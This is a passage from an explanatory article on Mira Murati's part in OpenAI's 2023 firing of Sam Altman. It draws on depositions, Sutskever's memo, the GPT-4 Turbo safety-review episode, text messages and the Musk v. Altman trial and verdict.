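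Murati's known complaints also concerned both management and safety. Brockman bypassing her and the human resources meetings were management problems that could have arisen at any company. But she supplied the evidence that Altman had misreported a lawyer's opinion on whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of OpenAI's main model, needed a safety review. After reading Sutskever's deposition, Mowshowitz still held in *OpenAI The Battle of the Board Ilya's Testimony* that the fight was "mostly not" over AI safety. By then he was blaming Murati more directly for how it ended, writing that her refusal to back the directors "after setting things in motion" had been fatal to them. That judgement depends on her having known what she was setting in motion, which she would not have known if she expected the board to hire Altman a coach.

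## The documents and testimony from Musk v. Altman

### Murati's criticisms of September 2022

On 30 September 2022, more than a year before the firing, Murati listed her complaints about how Altman ran OpenAI and ways he could improve. The list became public in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, accused OpenAI's leaders of turning a charity into a moneymaking business. A magistrate judge ruled that the firing was relevant to the case, so lawyers could question the people involved under oath.

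*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026), an article for The Verge, quotes the 2022 document at length. "Constant panic around our projects, people, goals, etc generates chaos and churn," Murati wrote. She wrote that OpenAI talked about focus but tried to do everything at once, because its teams kept facing pressure to change priorities and move people around. She did not want to hear about Altman's concerns from other people, and told him that he undermined the company's leadership when he went around her. She also wrote that the company's top goal was $100 million in revenue and that Altman didn't mind how the company reached it.

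Some of that pressure may have come from outside OpenAI. Heath (2026), in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes a filing in which Musk's lawyers wrote that Microsoft wanted to see $100 million in revenue before it committed its next $10 billion. Microsoft and OpenAI began negotiating that investment in summer 2022. Murati made similar complaints to colleagues that year. In a group text about the competitor Stability AI, which Heath also reproduces, she objected to rushing out a release "in a couple of weeks at any cost" because Stability was about to publish a similar model.

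Murati's main suggestion was that Altman "get informed". She had noticed that he would tell her a person or team was failing while also saying he didn't really know what was going on. When he was unsure, she wrote, he should come to her first, then hold in-depth reviews until he understood the situation, and propose changes through official channels. She wrote as someone who expected to keep working for him. Her suggestions would also have given her control over much of what he heard about the company, which a chief executive might reasonably resist.

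This document could be the private memo that the Times reported. Murati apparently gave it to Altman directly, it criticises his management, and it was written early enough for her to have mentioned it to directors in October 2023. But the Times gave no date for the memo, and Murati could easily have written more than one such document.

Sutskever's memo included a screenshot of what a lawyer called "Mira's review of Sam", just after the pages on the human resources meetings that allegedly followed her feedback. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever confirmed that he had got the screenshot from Murati, but neither he nor the lawyer said when the review was written. It might be the September 2022 document, the private memo (which may be the same text), or something else, such as an answer to a routine staff survey. Whichever it was, the independent directors received at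 least one of Murati's written criticisms of Altman. The Times had reported only that she described one to them.

### How Sutskever's memo came about

Sutskever testified that he had already been discussing Altman with the independent directors when D'Angelo, or possibly all three together, asked whether he had screenshots. He sent the resulting 52-page memo only to those three, as a disappearing email, because he was afraid it would leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

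He told the lawyers that he had wanted the directors to know how Altman behaved and that he thought the appropriate action was "termination". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

In 2024, Sutskever's lawyer denied that Sutskever had approached the board. The directors' request for the memo supports that denial only with respect to the memo, because Sutskever had already told them what he thought of Altman by the time they asked for it.

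### What Sutskever took from Murati

Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, went through the memo section by section and asked Sutskever who had told him each thing and whether he had checked it.

According to one section, Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever had not asked Lightcap about it. Murati had also told him that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, and that Altman had set Daniela Amodei against her. Sutskever had not asked Brockman about Stripe. "It didn't occur to me," he said when Eddy asked why.

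The memo did suggest that the directors talk to other people, including the research executive Bob McGrew. Sutskever didn't know whether they had, and he recalled no discussion with them about doing so. This fits WilmerHale's finding that the board acted without a full inquiry, and it means that a large part of the written case against Altman came through Murati and no one had checked it.

Eddy asked whether relying on second-hand knowledge had been a mistake. Sutskever replied that it could be very useful but was "an invitation for further investigation". He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". This was a serious concession about his method, but when Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no. He still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, so he had some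 reason to accommodate its lawyer.

The unchecked claims may still be true. The New Yorker later interviewed several Y Combinator founders and partners and concluded that Altman's departure from Y Combinator had not been entirely mutual, although Altman maintains that nobody fired him. Sutskever also testified to some of the conduct from his own experience, including the conflicting things Altman had told him and Pachocki.

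### The GPT-4 Turbo review

The best-documented item Murati supplied concerns the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. Altman told her that the legal department had decided the model could skip the deployment safety board, the internal panel that reviewed new models before release. Murati then checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel. According to the New Yorker, she asked him on Slack, and he replied, "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression."

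Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that Murati then concluded that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying were "not the same thing", and to be safe she made sure the model went through the board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department, she answered, "No."

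Sutskever put the episode in his memo under a heading that accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion. All the screenshots in that section came from Murati. At his deposition, Sutskever admitted that he had never spoken to Kwon about it. He did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had thought he knew Altman's position at the time, "but I knew it through secondhand knowledge".

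The evidence here is still better than for most of the memo because it includes a written reply from Kwon, the general counsel, who had no obvious reason to hurt Altman. The reply shows that Altman's statement did not match Kwon's view, but not that Altman knew this when he spoke. Kwon's word "impression" allows for a misunderstanding, or a conversation with another lawyer. An OpenAI representative told the New Yorker that the matter was "not a big deal", which disputes its importance but not the facts. The company has a point about the result, since the model got its review. But that happened because Murati didn't take Altman's word, and the directors could not count on an executive to double-check him every time.

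### Six incidents behind the board's decision

In a deposition from 2025, a lawyer read Tasha McCauley a series of incidents and asked whether each had been among those that led the board to fire Altman. In the excerpt that Heath published, she confirmed six:

- Altman had dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board. (McCauley put this one more mildly, saying that the failure to add independent and safety-minded members "exacerbated our concerns".)
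- He had told the directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when it had not approved them all.
- He had not disclosed that a test of GPT-4 went ahead in India without a safety board review.
- He had not informed the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- He had falsely claimed that McCauley said Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He had misrepresented the legal department's view of GPT-4 Turbo.

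McCauley was agreeing to a lawyer's wording, so the list is not her own ranking and may not be complete. It is still useful for judging how much Murati contributed to the board's decision. The only item that clearly reached the directors through Murati's evidence was GPT-4 Turbo, of which McCauley added that "we saw screenshots to that effect". The directors already knew that they had not heard about ChatGPT beforehand, and McCauley knew what she had or hadn't said about Toner. None of the six items concerns panic, churn or shifting priorities, the main complaints in Murati's 2022 document.

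In her deposition, also excerpted by Heath, Toner described distrust that began well before October 2023. That April, Altman emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo step down over a conflict of interest, because a Quora product called Poe used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. The directors had already agreed on a stricter test, which required a director to be closely involved with a company training its own competing models, and Quora trained none. Toner came to think that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to remove a director who had become more active in overseeing them. That suspicion came from the board's own emails, so Murati could hardly have planted it.

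### Murati's testimony

Murati did not appear in court. The jury watched a recording of her deposition on 6 May 2026. Her concern, she said, was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She said he had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her and others. (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* has her blaming Musk for the chaos. That is probably a slip, since she had used the same word in her 2022 criticisms of Altman.)

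A lawyer asked Murati whether by the autumn of 2023 she had perceived Altman as not candid, truthful or honest with her. After a very long pause, she said, "Not always." She answered yes when asked whether he had undermined her as chief technology officer and whether he had pitted executives against one another. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) takes the exchange from Mike Isaac's posts about the hearing.

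In these answers, Murati confirmed under oath the substance of what the Times had attributed to her through unnamed sources. Sutskever's memo opens with the same charges, that Altman lied, undermined his executives and pitted them against one another. Her testimony is weaker as support for the memo, because Sutskever drew heavily on her when he wrote it and the two accounts therefore come largely from the same witness.

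Murati also testified that her criticism was "completely management related". She said she had a hard job in a complex organisation and wanted Altman to "lead with clarity, and not undermine my ability to do my job". This seems odd given that the GPT-4 Turbo incident concerned a safety review. Most likely, she objected to getting unreliable information from her boss, whatever the subject, and dealt with the safety question herself by sending the model to review. The directors could reasonably see the same incident as a safety matter. Three of McCauley's six incidents concern safety reviews, so Murati's screenshots fitted a pattern that already worried the board.

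Despite these concerns, Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification for firing him. She said OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". That explanation matches her public actions during the five days, and text messages from that weekend show what she was doing in private.

### Her texts, and Toner's criticism

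On 16 November 2023, Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed the document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. Field describes 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged between early Sunday evening and Monday morning about whether he could come back. Altman asked her whether her talks with the board were going "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Directionally very bad." He asked to join the meeting, and she told him the directors didn't want him there. He offered to walk away if that would help. The "directionally very bad" exchange inspired "countless memes" during the trial, according to Fortune (2026).

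Murati then told him that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". The directors may well have appointed her without explaining themselves, as Mowshowitz understood from Hagey's account, but they had given her their reasons by the time they were replacing her with Emmett Shear, whom she described to Altman as a "rando twitch guy". So when she called their actions "perplexing" in March 2024, she can't have meant that nobody had told her why they acted. She may have meant that the reasons did not seem to justify the risk to the company.

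Other messages show her working for his return. Altman asked whether D'Angelo knew she had rehired him, and she said yes. She told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, she was "not putting my name on this", apparently meaning the board's Sunday statement in defence of the firing. She hoped Nadella could help undo the decision. On Monday she wrote to Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were close to getting the board to resign and that Sutskever had signed "our petition". Her signature was the first on the employees' letter.

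In testimony that Field reports, Toner said Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the firing. Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow", Toner said, without realising "that she was the wind". Murati had told the board that she didn't want to be interim chief executive unless it could "legitimize" its decision. In Toner's view, she failed to grasp, "either willfully or not", that her own support would have made the decision legitimate.

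"Passive" is hard to reconcile with the texts, which show Murati actively working for the other side. Toner also had a reason to spread the blame for a decision that had cost her a board seat. But she went on to say that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had been "a significant factor in our decision to fire Sam". This is far better evidence that Murati's words helped bring about the firing than the Times had in 2024, because it is sworn testimony from one of the four people who voted. It also suggests that the directors kept quiet about Murati's role partly because they were waiting for her to disclose it. If she thought she had only been asking for a better-managed company, she would not have seen why she owed them that disclosure.

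### Altman's answers and the verdict

Altman took the stand on 12 May to answer the accusation that he "stole a charity" (Ruwitch, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). He also faced claims that he was a prolific liar (Ars Technica, *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial*, 2026). Bloomberg Government quotes one of his replies, "I have heard people say that," which concedes only that others have said something. When The Verge asked him why the board had lost trust in him, he said that would be "a better question for them", according to Peters. OpenAI's "not a big deal" responded to Murati more directly than either remark.

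Altman's honesty became a theme of the closing arguments, which Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* describes. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that the firing showed even OpenAI's board hadn't trusted Altman, and told the jurors that if they didn't believe him, the defendants could not win. Eddy answered that every other important witness had corroborated Altman and that no one had corroborated Musk. That may be fair about the dispute over OpenAI's founding, but Murati had testified that Altman told her something untrue about a safety review.

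On 18 May, the nine-person advisory jury found after two hours of deliberation that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), and it did not decide whether Murati's claims were true. Musk said he would appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).
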